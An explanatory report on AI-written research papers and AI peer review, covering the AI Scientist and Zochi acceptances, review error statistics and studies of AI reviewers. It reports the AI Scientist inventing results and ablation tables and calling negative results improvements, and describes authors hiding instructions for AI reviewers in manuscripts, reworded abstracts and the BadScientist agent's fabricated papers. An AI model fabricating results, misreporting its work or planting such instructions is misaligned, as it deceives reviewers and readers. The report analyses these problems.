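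The paper is about a type of neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time. The AI Scientist added a penalty for large differences between the network's representations of successive items. This was meant to help the network solve arithmetic expressions it had not seen before. The penalty did not help, so the paper suited a workshop on negative results.

The team also reviewed the paper themselves, by the standards of the main conference, and found faults. The paper never properly explains why the penalty should work. It credits a 2016 textbook with inventing the type of network, which dates from 1997. It could also mislead readers into thinking that the penalty applied to the network's hidden state, a kind of running memory, when it applied to the representations of the inputs. One referee described the method in this mistaken way and gave the paper a 7, with a confidence of 4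 out of 5. Another gave it a 6 with a confidence of 2, the level for someone who quite likely did not understand central parts of the paper.

The most serious problem was data leakage caused by the code. The program drew the training and test expressions at random without removing duplicates, so about 57% of the test data also appeared in the training data. Neither of the two reviews that Lu and colleagues print mentions the overlap, and a referee who had only the manuscript would have had almost no way to discover it.

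The team concluded that one of the three papers met the workshop's standard and none met that of ICLR's main conference. Jodi Schneider, the information scientist, told Scientific American that a mediocre graduate student could surely get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70% of submissions. Three papers are too few to show whether the system is better or worse than that student. With one success in three, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1% to 91%, and that rate would apply only to papers that people had selected. The experiment did show that an AI system could write, without human editing, a paper that three referees thought good enough for a workshop.

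### Zochi at ACL

Later in 2025 a more selective venue, ACL, accepted a paper by Zochi, a research agent from the company Intology, for its main conference. The paper is about weaknesses in language models' safeguards. ACL (2025) received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700 for the main conference, about one in five. According to Intology's announcement, reposted on LessWrong as *zochi publishes a paper*, the paper's final score was in the top 8.2% of submissions.

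According to Intology, people chose only the general subject. Zochi picked the research direction, devised the method, ran the experiments and wrote the text. People then made the figures, corrected the formatting and minor writing errors, and checked all the results and code before submission. They also answered the referees' comments.

The checking and the replies to referees matter more than the figures. If Intology's staff had found a serious error, the paper would presumably never have reached ACL, and a good reply can change a referee's mind. The acceptance is therefore evidence about Zochi together with the experts who checked and defended its work. The paper also had an advantage because an ICLR workshop had already accepted an earlier version.

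Intology submitted only this paper, saying that it considered the paper valuable enough to publish and did not want to overwhelm the review process. Intology did not state in its announcement how many papers Zochi wrote that were not worth submitting.

A third company, Autoscience, made a similar claim about its system Carl, saying that ICLR workshops accepted Carl's papers before the AI Scientist's. Lu and colleagues object that people wrote one section of those papers and edited others, that the papers went to a track for "tiny papers" with a much lower bar for acceptance, and that the referees on average recommended rejecting each paper. Papers accepted at ICLR workshops can evidently differ a great deal in how much people contributed and in the standard they had to meet.

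### Hidden and open acceptances in 2026

It is hard to say how many AI-written papers main conferences and journals have accepted since then. In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, Raffel writes that reputable conferences have accepted papers produced with elaborate agent systems. He calls this a debatable achievement and prefers not to link to the systems.

Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference does not allow purely AI-written papers, but that conferences and journals usually have no reliable way to detect them. The academic publisher De Gruyter Brill also refuses AI-generated papers, mainly because an AI tool cannot take responsibility for its work, according to its *AI-Policy for Authors*. A ban that editors cannot enforce gives authors a reason to hide what the AI did, so the publicly known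 cases are probably only some of the total. Hsu's paper in *Physics Letters B* does not mention that GPT-5 supplied the main idea, so it would be easy to mistake for an ordinary human paper.

Most venues that openly accept AI-written papers, such as Agents4Science, were set up to study them. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Medical AI Scientist*, report that the International Conference on AI Scientists accepted a paper by their system after peer review. They also asked ten experts to rate the system's papers and human-written ones without knowing which were which. They conclude that the system's papers approach the level of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical imaging, and surpass those of two other conferences. A NeurIPS 2026 workshop on automated research has a separate track for AI-led papers, with a public trial of AI reviewing.

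A co-editor of the *Journal of Controversial Ideas* writes in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that the journal now receives articles written mostly or entirely by language models. The co-editor asks why the journal should reject such an article if the best human and AI reviewers agree that it meets the journal's standards. This is a good question, but it is about the article and not the ability of the system that wrote it.

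### Is blind review a fair test of an AI system?

Lu and colleagues suggest that blind review is perhaps the "ultimate and fairest test" of their system's work. They compare it to the Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell it from a human. The AI Scientist's papers went through the same process as human papers, and the referees did not know which were which, so they could not mark a paper down for being machine-written. Unlike the system's builders, the referees had no stake in its success. They can also judge open-ended work, which a program that only compares a result with a target cannot.

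Kirgis and colleagues think that peer review often cannot support the conclusions people draw from it. They object that its decisions are noisy, that referees check too little, and that developers can hide their rejections. But blind review has an advantage over their own alternative, in which researchers with an unpublished paper grade an agent's attempt at the same question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that these graders know a machine wrote the attempt and may prefer their own approach.

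The noise is the easiest of these problems to deal with, because it averages out over many papers. If a developer submitted 200 unselected papers to a conference that accepts a quarter of submissions, and 50 were accepted, that would be fairly good evidence that referees like the system's papers about as much as the average human submission. Noise makes conclusions unreliable only when they rest on a few papers, as they do in the AI Scientist and Zochi experiments. However, 200 papers with three referees each would require 600 reviews by volunteers, and few conferences would agree to that.

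Adding referees does not make up for shallow checking if none of them can see the error, such as test data that leaked into the training data. Conferences match papers to referees automatically, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that the referee may be inexperienced or not an expert on the subject. They doubt that someone with a few hours and no stake in the question would establish whether an AI-generated finding is correct, new and useful.

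The same review also gives less assurance about a machine's paper than about a person's. Referees normally trust that authors ran the experiments they describe, which usually works for people because they can lose their careers if they invent data. Lu and colleagues report that the AI Scientist occasionally made up entire results, and that early versions invented tables of ablation results when they had no data. The system also sometimes described a negative result as an improvement. Blind reviewers trust both kinds of author equally, although the AI system's record does not justify that trust.

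A developer can hide rejections by generating many papers cheaply, submitting them all and announcing only the acceptances. Lu and colleagues instead submitted to one workshop, reported all three verdicts and published the numbers behind their selection. Other developers could do the same by telling the organizers in advance how many papers they will submit, but they are not required to.

### What one acceptance is worth

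The 2021 experiment gives a rough idea of how much an acceptance proves. Lu and colleagues used it to get a human benchmark for their Automated Reviewer. They left out withdrawn papers, treated the first committee's decisions as correct and counted the second committee's disagreements as errors. The second committee accepted 96 of the 558 papers that the first rejected, a false-accept rate of 17%, and rejected 107 of the 206 that the first accepted, a false-reject rate of 52%.

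Suppose that a share *p* of a system's papers is good and that its developer submits papers without selecting them. A good paper has a 48% chance of acceptance and a bad one a 17% chance, so the probability that an accepted paper is good is

0.48*p* / (0.48*p* + 0.17(1 − *p*)).

If 5% of the system's papers are good, the probability that an accepted one is good is 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.1615), or about 13%. For the ordinary submissions to NeurIPS in 2021, *p* was 206 out of 764, or 27%, and the same formula gives 51%. The referees and their error rates are the same in both cases, so an accepted paper from the AI system is much less likely to be good only because the system submits many more bad papers for each good one.

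A developer who wants one acceptance to announce does not need any good papers. If each bad paper has a 17% chance of acceptance and the decisions are independent, ten bad papers have about an 84% chance (1 − 0.83¹⁰) of yielding at least one acceptance. The chance would be lower if the papers shared a fault that many referees recognize, as papers by the same system may. A developer could also resubmit a single bad paper, which at 17% a time would have about a 53% chance of being accepted within four attempts. People also resubmit rejected papers, though not only bad ones. According to Beygelzimer and colleagues, other high-quality venues eventually published more than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014.

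The odds are even better at a lenient venue. A workshop that accepts 70% of its submissions may well accept half of the bad ones, and if it does, there is an 88% chance that at least one of three bad papers will be accepted.

"Good" here means only that the other committee would have accepted the paper. By this standard, the AI Scientist's workshop paper was probably good, because all three referees scored it above the acceptance threshold, even though most of its test data were also in its training data.

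Treating one committee as infallible also makes the other look worse than it is. Suppose instead that both committees were judging the same underlying quality, were equally reliable, and made independent mistakes. To agree as often as they did in 2021, each would have to be right about 84% of the time. If 5% of the system's papers were good, an accepted one would then have about a 22% chance of being good, instead of 13%, so most of its accepted papers would still be bad. The true chance could be even lower if there are mistakes that every committee makes, such as overlooking a fault in the code, because these would not show up in the experiment.

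The error rates come from papers that were almost certainly written by people. Bad AI-written papers may be more polished than bad human ones and so fool more referees, or they may have obvious faults and fool fewer. Working out how much to trust an acceptance also requires an estimate of how many of the system's papers are good, which is what the acceptance was supposed to show.

### More submissions than referees can handle

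NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014 and 9,122 in 2021. By 2026 the number had reached around 40,000, according to Raffel. He found that a coding agent given a few earlier papers and a generic outline of the research process can produce a plausible submission after a few hours of computing. He thinks AI is probably speeding up many parts of human research too, so the rise doesn't show how many papers agents wrote by themselves.

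In 2021 the conference had more than 8,000 referees. It would need about 35,000 to give each of 40,000 papers as much attention, and many of the additional referees would presumably have less experience. Kirgis and colleagues expect AI-generated submissions to make the problems of peer review worse. The evidence from earlier growth is more reassuring, because submissions grew fivefold between 2014 and 2021 but the committees disagreed about as often in both years. However, people wrote nearly all of the additional papers, and each paper still took months to write.

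Even if referees stay as reliable as they were, receiving many more weak papers lowers the value of an acceptance as evidence of quality. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers, 27% of them good in the sense used above, and then another 10,000 from AI systems, 5% of them good. With the 2021 error rates, the share of accepted papers that are good falls from 51% to 35%, and the number accepted rises from 2,500 to about 4,400. If the conference has no room for them and raises its threshold, its choices may become more arbitrary, as they were for talks and spotlights in 2021.

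Preprint servers face the same pressure. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, a large server whose moderators screen papers but do not referee them, limited each submitter to two papers a month. arXiv's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026) calls the cap a stopgap in response to AI. It reports that monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

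Submissions rose despite the cap, to a record 42,152 in October, Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026). This is not very surprising, because most researchers probably never posted three papers in a month, and a limit on each submitter does not limit how many people submit.

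## How peer review can be gamed, and how well AI reviewers judge

Conferences short of referees have begun to use AI reviewers, language models that write a peer review or score a paper. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. The organizers also added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) calls this the largest deployment of AI reviewers so far.

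Many referees use AI without any such arrangement. In a 2025 survey of 1,645 researchers by the publisher Frontiers, 53% of reviewers reported using AI tools, according to News Ghana's *Artificial Intelligence Reshapes Scientific Peer Review as Adoption Surges*. They mostly used them to draft reports or summarize papers, and only about 19% used them to assess methods, statistics or experimental design.

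### Comparisons with human reviews

King and Worthington compared AI reviews with unusually good human ones. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a service that pays outside experts well to comment on academics' drafts before journal submission. King directs the Harvard institute behind it. The study covered all 124 eligible papers from 2019 to 2026, with 134 human reviews. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with only the instructions the human reviewers had received and once with a purpose-written prompt and web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the AI reviews with the human ones in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

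GPT-5.5 compared pairs of reviews, one by an AI and one by a human, and preferred the AI review overall in every pair, according to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*. Three former journal editors each judged ten pairs without knowing which reviews were the AI's, and chose the AI review 87% of the time. The AI reviews made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews and contained no invented sources.

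A model may rate AI-written reviews higher because of their style. GPT-5.5 also first ranked the reviews overall without seeing the manuscripts, so it could have rewarded criticisms that sounded good but were wrong. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 still rated the AI review higher in at least 132 of 134 pairs when it had the full manuscript. The editors' verdict is better evidence that people would find the AI reviews useful, though it covers only ten pairs. King told Times Higher Education that he had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing, so wishful thinking probably doesn't explain the result. But he and Worthington did not measure whether following the AI's advice improved papers.

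They also cite two studies of ordinary journal reviews with opposite results. For 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human referees raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) examined individual criticisms instead of whole reviews. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers were agents that could search the web and open a paper's supplementary files and code. A scientist from the paper's subfield judged whether each criticism was correct, then, if it was, whether it was significant, and finally whether it came with enough evidence. The scientists also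 picked the best and worst human referee of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Top marks on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

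The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms mattered more. About a quarter of their criticisms were ones no human reviewer made, and 82% of those were correct.

The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine. The limit may have helped the AI, because keeping only the five strongest points raises a reviewer's average score, though Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a handicap. The best human referees' criticisms received top marks on all three questions 544 times, compared with 259 times for GPT-5.2's. An author would probably have learned more from the best human's longer list, but would also have had to read more minor points.

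### Planted errors

Comparing two reviews does not easily reveal an error that both reviewers missed. Researchers therefore also test reviewers on papers with known errors, which the researchers often inserted themselves.

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. A reviewer can notice a missing detail only by knowing that it should be there, whereas a wrong number is visible in the text. This gap is worrying for AI-generated research, because an agent that reports only the best of ten runs has omitted the other nine.

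*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, gives results for 11 models on a larger test of 200 papers with 717 known problems. GPT-6 Astra found every known problem in 92 of the papers, and no other model did so in more than 49. Only 32 of the 717 problems were found by all 11 models, and 72 were found by none. On average, the models found half of the problems in formal results but only 35% of the claims in the prose that went beyond what the mathematics supported.

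The tools an AI reviewer can use affect how many errors it finds. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested whether 12 systems could find them. On the astrophysics papers, Claude found more mathematical and numerical errors when it worked as an agent than when it answered in a single step, and a system that had to look up the references found by far the most citation errors. On the machine learning papers, that system found no more citation errors than the best single model, apparently because the models already knew the literature.

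An AI reviewer can also mention the faulty part of a paper without checking it. *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026) analyses 1,445 AI reviews of papers in which a figure contradicts the text. Five of the six models mentioned the faulty item in 55% of their reviews but diagnosed the contradiction in fewer than 1%. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, diagnosed it in 15%. A comment about a figure is therefore weak evidence that the model compared the figure with the text.

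Instructions also help AI reviewers find errors, though not always enough. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older open models on 165 submissions to ICLR 2026. The models found 12% of the verified errors, and 22% after Alharbi added one sentence telling them to verify the paper's claims.

Human referees do not set a high standard for finding errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a trial in which 522 human reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors, or 29%. That is close to the rate for the worst system in Litvak's test, but the two figures can't be compared directly because the papers and errors were different.

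### Advice and verdicts

An AI review can be better than a good human one and still miss serious errors, because giving advice and reaching a verdict are different tasks. The rapidPeer service tells its reviewers to help the author and not to focus on whether the paper meets a journal's standard, so King and Worthington tested advice rather than verdicts. If a paper contains ten errors, a reviewer who finds seven has helped the author but still missed three.

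If a reviewer finds each of a paper's ten errors with a probability of 71%, independently of the others, it will find about seven on average, and the chance of finding all ten is 0.71¹⁰, or about 3%. An editor who wants to know whether the paper is sound has to worry about the errors the reviewer missed, and can't infer from a long list of correct criticisms that the rest of the paper is fine.

False alarms are the opposite problem. Litvak did not measure them, and they can make a sensitive reviewer nearly useless for screening. Suppose that 5% of papers have a fatal flaw, and that an AI reviewer reports one in 71% of those papers but also in 15% of the sound ones. The share of its reports that are right is then

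0.05 × 0.71 / (0.05 × 0.71 + 0.95 × 0.15) ≈ 20%.

An author can dismiss a falsely reported flaw in a few minutes because they did the work. But an editor who rejected every paper with a reported flaw would reject four sound papers for each unsound one.

### The Automated Reviewer

Lu and colleagues, who built the AI Scientist, wanted to score many papers cheaply rather than give feedback on them. They built the Automated Reviewer, a language model that writes five reviews following the NeurIPS reviewer guidelines and then acts as a senior reviewer to make the final decision.

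Lu and colleagues compared the AI reviewer's decisions on ICLR papers with the conference's own. They measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of accepted papers it also accepted and the share of rejected papers it also rejected. They used the 2021 NeurIPS experiment as their human benchmark.

| | Accepted the "good" papers | Rejected the "bad" papers | Balanced accuracy |
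|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS committee, 2021 | 48% | 83% | 66% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR papers of 2025 | 83% | 48% | 66% |

The model could not have seen the 2025 decisions in training, so memory does not explain its score. Lu and colleagues conclude that it matches the collective judgement of human reviewers "with high fidelity". The averages match, but the human committee rejected about half of the good papers, while the Automated Reviewer accepted about half of the bad ones. It made the right decision on 63% of the 2025 papers, compared with the 56% that would have come from rejecting every paper.

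If most AI-generated papers are bad, leniency is a worse fault in a reviewer than strictness. If 5% of a system's papers are good, a paper accepted by the Automated Reviewer has about an 8% chance of being good, compared with about 13% for one accepted by the human committee. Lu and colleagues could make the Automated Reviewer stricter by changing its acceptance threshold. It scored 0.65 on a measure of ranking that doesn't depend on the threshold, the same as the human committee, where 0.5 is chance.

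They then used the Automated Reviewer to compare papers that the AI Scientist had written using older and newer language models. Scores rose steadily with the model's release date, and they also rose with the amount of computing used per paper. Lu and colleagues conclude that the papers' quality is rising and that future versions of the system will be much more capable.

The Automated Reviewer follows a conference's guidelines, and its builders checked it against a conference's decisions, so at best it measures how acceptable a paper is. Its scores could rise because the experiments improved, because the writing improved, or because newer models write in a style the reviewer scores highly. It reads only the manuscript, so, like the human referees, it could not have seen the data leakage in the AI Scientist's workshop paper. When Meng and colleagues ran the AI Scientist on a newer model than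 any available for that workshop, rerunning the code still reproduced fewer than half of the reported scores. Better research is probably part of the explanation for the Automated Reviewer's rising scores, because language models have improved so much at coding and reasoning, but the trend cannot show how large a part.

Lu and colleagues also report that papers by recent models approach the borderline for acceptance at a workshop. This finding is less secure than the upward trend because it depends on the AI reviewer's threshold for acceptance. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 models review submissions to ICLR 2027. Even when told that the conference accepts 30% of papers, two versions of Claude Opus differed by 79 percentage points in the share they would accept. On a set of 57 papers, Opus 4.6 and 5.5 ranked the papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73,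 but the shares they accepted differed by 44 points. A developer who changes the reviewer between two tests may therefore see measured quality rise or fall sharply even when the papers' actual quality hasn't changed.

Some untuned models hardly distinguish between papers. *PaperScorer* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, accepted more than 99% of the ICLR papers it read, and that changing the prompt did not make it more accurate than always giving the more common verdict.

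Agents4Science, the conference for papers with an AI system as lead author, ran three AI reviewers on all 315 submissions, and people also reviewed 79 of them. According to *Research Analysis*, an online study of the scores, the AI reviewers differed by an average of 2.4 points on a six-point scale. A companion post, *can ai replace human paper reviewers*, reports that they scored papers about a point higher than people did and always reported full confidence. Its author had AI models collect and analyse the data.

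Other developers treat agreement between models as proof of accuracy. In *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) had three models score 75 AI-written papers. Gemini's and Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.907, which Ravideshik and Kejriwal say validates the scores. GPT-5.4's scores had a correlation of only about 0.32 with those of either model. Ravideshik and Kejriwal infer that GPT-5.4 uses different criteria, but the same numbers would result if GPT-5.4 were right and the other two shared a bias.

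Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers tend to make the same points. When each criticism by one AI reviewer was paired with each criticism by another, 21% of the pairs made the same point about the same thing, compared with 3% for two human referees. Part of the gap comes from the length of the lists, because two identical lists of four points match in 4 of 16 pairs (25%), while two identical lists of nine match in 9 of 81 (11%). Even allowing for that, the AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped much more than the human referees' did.

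### Hidden instructions, new wording and invented results

AI reviewers also give authors new ways to cheat. Some have added instructions to their manuscripts, hidden from human readers, that ask a language model for a favourable review. This is plain misconduct, and conferences can ban it, search for it and punish it.

Cosmetic rewriting, or "paper laundering", is harder to police because it looks like ordinary editing. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model reword only the abstracts of 100 papers, about 3.5% of the text, then had GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash review the papers again. Their main results are for 80 papers that conferences had rejected. The new abstract significantly raised the AI reviewer's rating for about 38% of these, by an average of 0.88 points out of 10 with one reviewer and 1.31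 with the other. When the first AI review had recommended rejection, the success rate was over 50%.

The 38% overstates the effect somewhat. Li and colleagues tried three styles of rewriting and counted a success if any of them produced a significant rise. With a 5% chance of a false positive for each style, up to 14% of papers could count as successes by luck. One of the styles also exaggerated the findings, which is more than a change of wording. But the reworded papers also scored higher on soundness, even though the experiments it depends on were unchanged.

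AI reviewers can also accept papers with no experiments behind them. *BadScientist* (2025) built an agent that wrote papers about research nobody had done and relied entirely on presentation to make them convincing. In the agent's most successful setting, AI reviewers accepted 82% of its papers. The result is limited to reviewer models from 2025, and because no conference was involved, it does not show how many such papers would get past human referees.

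In BadScientist, the AI reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity and then gave it a score high enough for acceptance. A human editor who read "these results may be fabricated" would presumably not accept the paper. Averaging the reviewers' scores hides the warning, because suspected fraud is treated as one minor weakness among several strengths. A venue could instead require someone to resolve any such concern before it accepts a paper. That would only help with the papers that reviewers flag, and models asked to detect the fabricated papers did barely better than chance.

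An AI reviewer's scores may also depend on where a paper appears to come from. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o mini gave identical manuscripts lower marks when they seemed to come from less prestigious institutions. Alharbi swapped affiliations in the same way with two other models and found no effect, so this bias may vary by model. Conferences can largely avoid it by hiding author names.

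### Revising until the reviewer approves

When a referee points out a missing experiment, an author can improve the paper by running it. A research agent can do the same with an AI reviewer's feedback, but it can also keep submitting new versions until one is accepted, which may raise the score without improving the paper.

Suppose an agent writes 20 versions of a paper and changes only the wording. If the reviewer's scores for them vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the highest will be about 1.9 points above the average, purely because the agent picked the highest. If the versions also differ in real quality, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the winner will be about 2.1 points above the average. Only a fraction of this is real improvement, namely

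0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 20%,

or about 0.4 points. The more the reviewer's errors vary compared with the real quality of the drafts, the less a high score means. This is Goodhart's law again.

A system can also learn a reviewer's preferences in training. CycleResearcher, for example, has one agent that writes papers and another that reviews them, both trained with reinforcement learning. Ravideshik and Kejriwal report that its papers received an average quality score of 5.36, compared with 5.24 for human preprints and 5.69 for accepted papers. When they gave its papers to their own three reviewers, the averages were at most 1.87 out of 5. This would be expected if the system had learned one reviewer's preferences, but the test included no human papers, so we don't know how those reviewers would have scored them.

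The natural precaution is to judge the final version with a reviewer that wasn't used in the revisions. Using a different language model helps only partly. Li and colleagues found that abstracts reworded to get a better rating from one model often got better ratings from others too. A better check is one whose errors don't depend on wording, such as rerunning the code.

### Scientific slop

Editors might instead look for the marks that AI systems leave on their papers. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Science or Slop?*, define scientific slop as recurring breaks in the reasoning that connects the parts of a paper, each of which may look plausible alone. They measure six patterns:

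- sections, figures and tables that no other section refers to
- sentences that mostly repeat an earlier section
- claims in the introduction with nothing leading up to them
- citations that the authors do not compare or connect with other work
- diagrams of the method cluttered with details that do not explain it
- tables of results without a single concrete example anywhere in the paper

Each measure is a proportion, such as the share of citations that stand alone. Oh and colleagues paired 390 AI-generated papers with human papers on the same problem. Their measures identified the AI paper in 86% of pairs, compared with 50% by guessing. The best program that looks for statistical traces of AI in the wording identified it in 69%, as did AI reviewers that read the full text.

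All the human papers had been good enough for leading venues, while most of the AI papers were submissions to Agents4Science, which rejected the large majority of what it received. The measures may therefore partly distinguish good papers from poor ones, whoever wrote them. Oh and colleagues provide some support for this, since the measures also separated accepted from rejected ICLR papers better than chance in every year from 2017 to 2025. Distinguishing good papers from poor ones may be more useful to an editor than detecting AI, but picking out the AI paper in a pair is much easier than judging a single paper.

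The measures are easy to game. When Oh and colleagues told a model about the patterns and asked it to remove them, the scores improved but the reasoning did not. Anyone can add a cross-reference to a figure, for example, without improving the argument. Oh and colleagues then built a procedure that finds each instance of a pattern, proposes a change and checks it against the original manuscript, the code and the results files. It keeps only the changes that these records support. After up to three rounds, the remaining gap between the AI and human papers was 63% smaller than after the best other revision method. But a paper with none of the six patterns can still report an experiment that nobody ran.

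Records of the work help to catch faults as well as to repair them. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) describes a study by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah of hidden faults in research agents. An audit of the manuscript alone was right 53.7% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, since the test set was balanced between faulty and sound cases. With the records, it was right 81.5% of the time. A venue that asked for code and logs would also be harder for a system like BadScientist to fool, because the system would have to invent a complete, working experiment instead of a few tables.

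### Checking integrity and ranking worth

AI reviewers do best on questions that can be answered from the paper and its records. These include integrity checks, such as whether a table matches the log or whether a cited paper exists, and a person can usually confirm the answers quickly. The paper and its records don't show how much the work matters.

Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, therefore propose using language models to check manuscripts for critical problems rather than to write full reviews, which they think would invite manipulation. Vowels and Cummins (2026), in *Kurate*, apply a similar idea to published studies. Their system compares a clinical trial with its registration and protocol, and links each judgement to a passage of text. A reader who doubts a judgement can look up the passage, which is impossible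 with an overall score such as 6 out of 10.

Some direct evidence suggests that models are better at the first task. In *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) had GPT-4o referee papers from two finance meetings in 2024, then waited two years to see which appeared in the field's top three journals. Papers that the model scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to be published, after adjusting for the authors' reputations. This association came entirely from the model's judgements of correctness and clarity. Its judgements of originality and significance did not predict publication. The pattern was the same for accounting papers and with GPT-5.

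Lu, Luo and Yu conclude that models can check whether research is right but not whether it matters. Their test supports a narrower conclusion, because it measures worth by publication in three journals, whose editors can also be mistaken about what matters. The result doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues. In that study, scientists rated how significant the AI reviewers' criticisms were, and a reviewer can find an important flaw in a paper that is itself unimportant.

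Models can also make new work sound old. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked GPT-6 Astra about 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. When asked for a direct judgement, the model correctly identified 98% of the questions as unstudied, but it stated this plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. The rest suggested that others had already done part of the work. A referee who asked whether a study had been done before could easily be misled. When Zyskind built the answers from the model's separate judgement and its checks of the cited papers, 95% stated plainly that the question was unstudied. The problem is therefore mostly in how the model reports its judgement, and developers can probably fix it.

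Integrity and worth can be hard to separate. Whether an experiment tests its hypothesis is a question about soundness, but answering it takes an expert's judgement. *Tampered ML* (2026) gives models a published experimental design and a copy with a subtle flaw, and reports that they give persuasive reasons even when they choose the flawed one.

### Whether AI review favours conventional work

One argument for AI review is that it could be faster. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, mentions that his paper on how AI could relieve overburdened referees had been stuck in review for more than six months because at least one referee had stopped responding. King imagines a process taking a week and a half. He and Worthington suggest some journals could do without routine human reviews. The author would submit the paper with an AI review, generated using the journal's official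 prompt, and a reply to that review. An editor would then decide. King also thinks AI reviewers would be franker, because human referees, authors and editors try not to offend each other.

The Times Higher Education opinion article *AI is not a peer, so it can’t do peer review* argues that human referees do more than find errors, because they also take part in the field's arguments, care whether a finding is true, and can be embarrassed about getting it wrong. Its strongest objection is about accountability, since an author can question and persuade a person who is responsible for a decision. That is a reason not to let a model make the decision, but it could still advise. Turner similarly thinks AI reviews can help improve papers, but that deciding what to publish still requires an accountable editor with human reviewers whom the editor trusts.

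King and Worthington themselves warn that AI review could make science as a whole more uniform if everybody takes the same advice, and they cite evidence that models lean towards conventional and majority views. Each author might benefit from following the AI's suggestions even if the literature became duller.

*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) shows with a mathematical model how this could also make the literature wrong. Suppose the AI's answer to some question is false. Of 100 papers on the question, 30 were written with AI and repeat the false answer. The other 70 are original work, and 80% of them get the right answer. That makes 56 papers right and 44 wrong, so a reader who trusts the majority learns the truth. Now suppose an AI referee accepts every paper that agrees with its own answer and half of those that disagree. The published papers are then 28 right and 44 wrong, so the same reader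 would believe the false answer. The referee would have to accept at least 79% of the papers that disagree with it for most published papers to be right.

In the model, a correct dissenting paper is no more likely to persuade the referee than an incorrect one. This is too pessimistic, given how many planted errors current AI models find. But the conclusion holds even if the bias is only moderate, and the bias would do the most damage where the AI is confidently wrong and dissenting papers are most needed.

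Human referees may already be passing on some of this uniformity. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026) finds that reviews of the same paper have become less independent in the language-model era, in their claims as well as their wording. It does not show that AI use is the cause. If it is, an editor with three reports may have fewer than three independent opinions.

The effect of using AI reviewers depends on how many are on the panel. Kim and colleagues found that three AI reviewers commented on the same parts of a paper as the human referees 83% of the time, but made only 46% of the same criticisms. An author who got only AI reviews would therefore miss about half of the human referees' criticisms. Replacing just one of three human referees with an AI would leave the panel nearly as varied as before. AAAI was more cautious still, adding an AI review without replacing any human referees.

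## Citation counts: what they measure and how they are inflated

Referees judge a paper before most readers have seen it. Citations come later and from many more people, so they might seem a fairer test of whether the paper was worth publishing. Universities consider citations when hiring and promoting researchers, and some developers now train AI systems to propose ideas likely to attract many citations.

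### Why people cite

Authors cite a paper to credit an idea or method, to give background, to criticize it, or because everyone else in the field cites it. A citation count adds all of these together, so papers criticizing the "arsenic life" paper raised its count.

Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) asked 9,380 authors about 17,154 references in their own papers. The authors said 54% of the references had little or no influence on them. References to the most highly cited papers were two to three times as likely to reflect a real influence, so a very high count is some evidence of influence.

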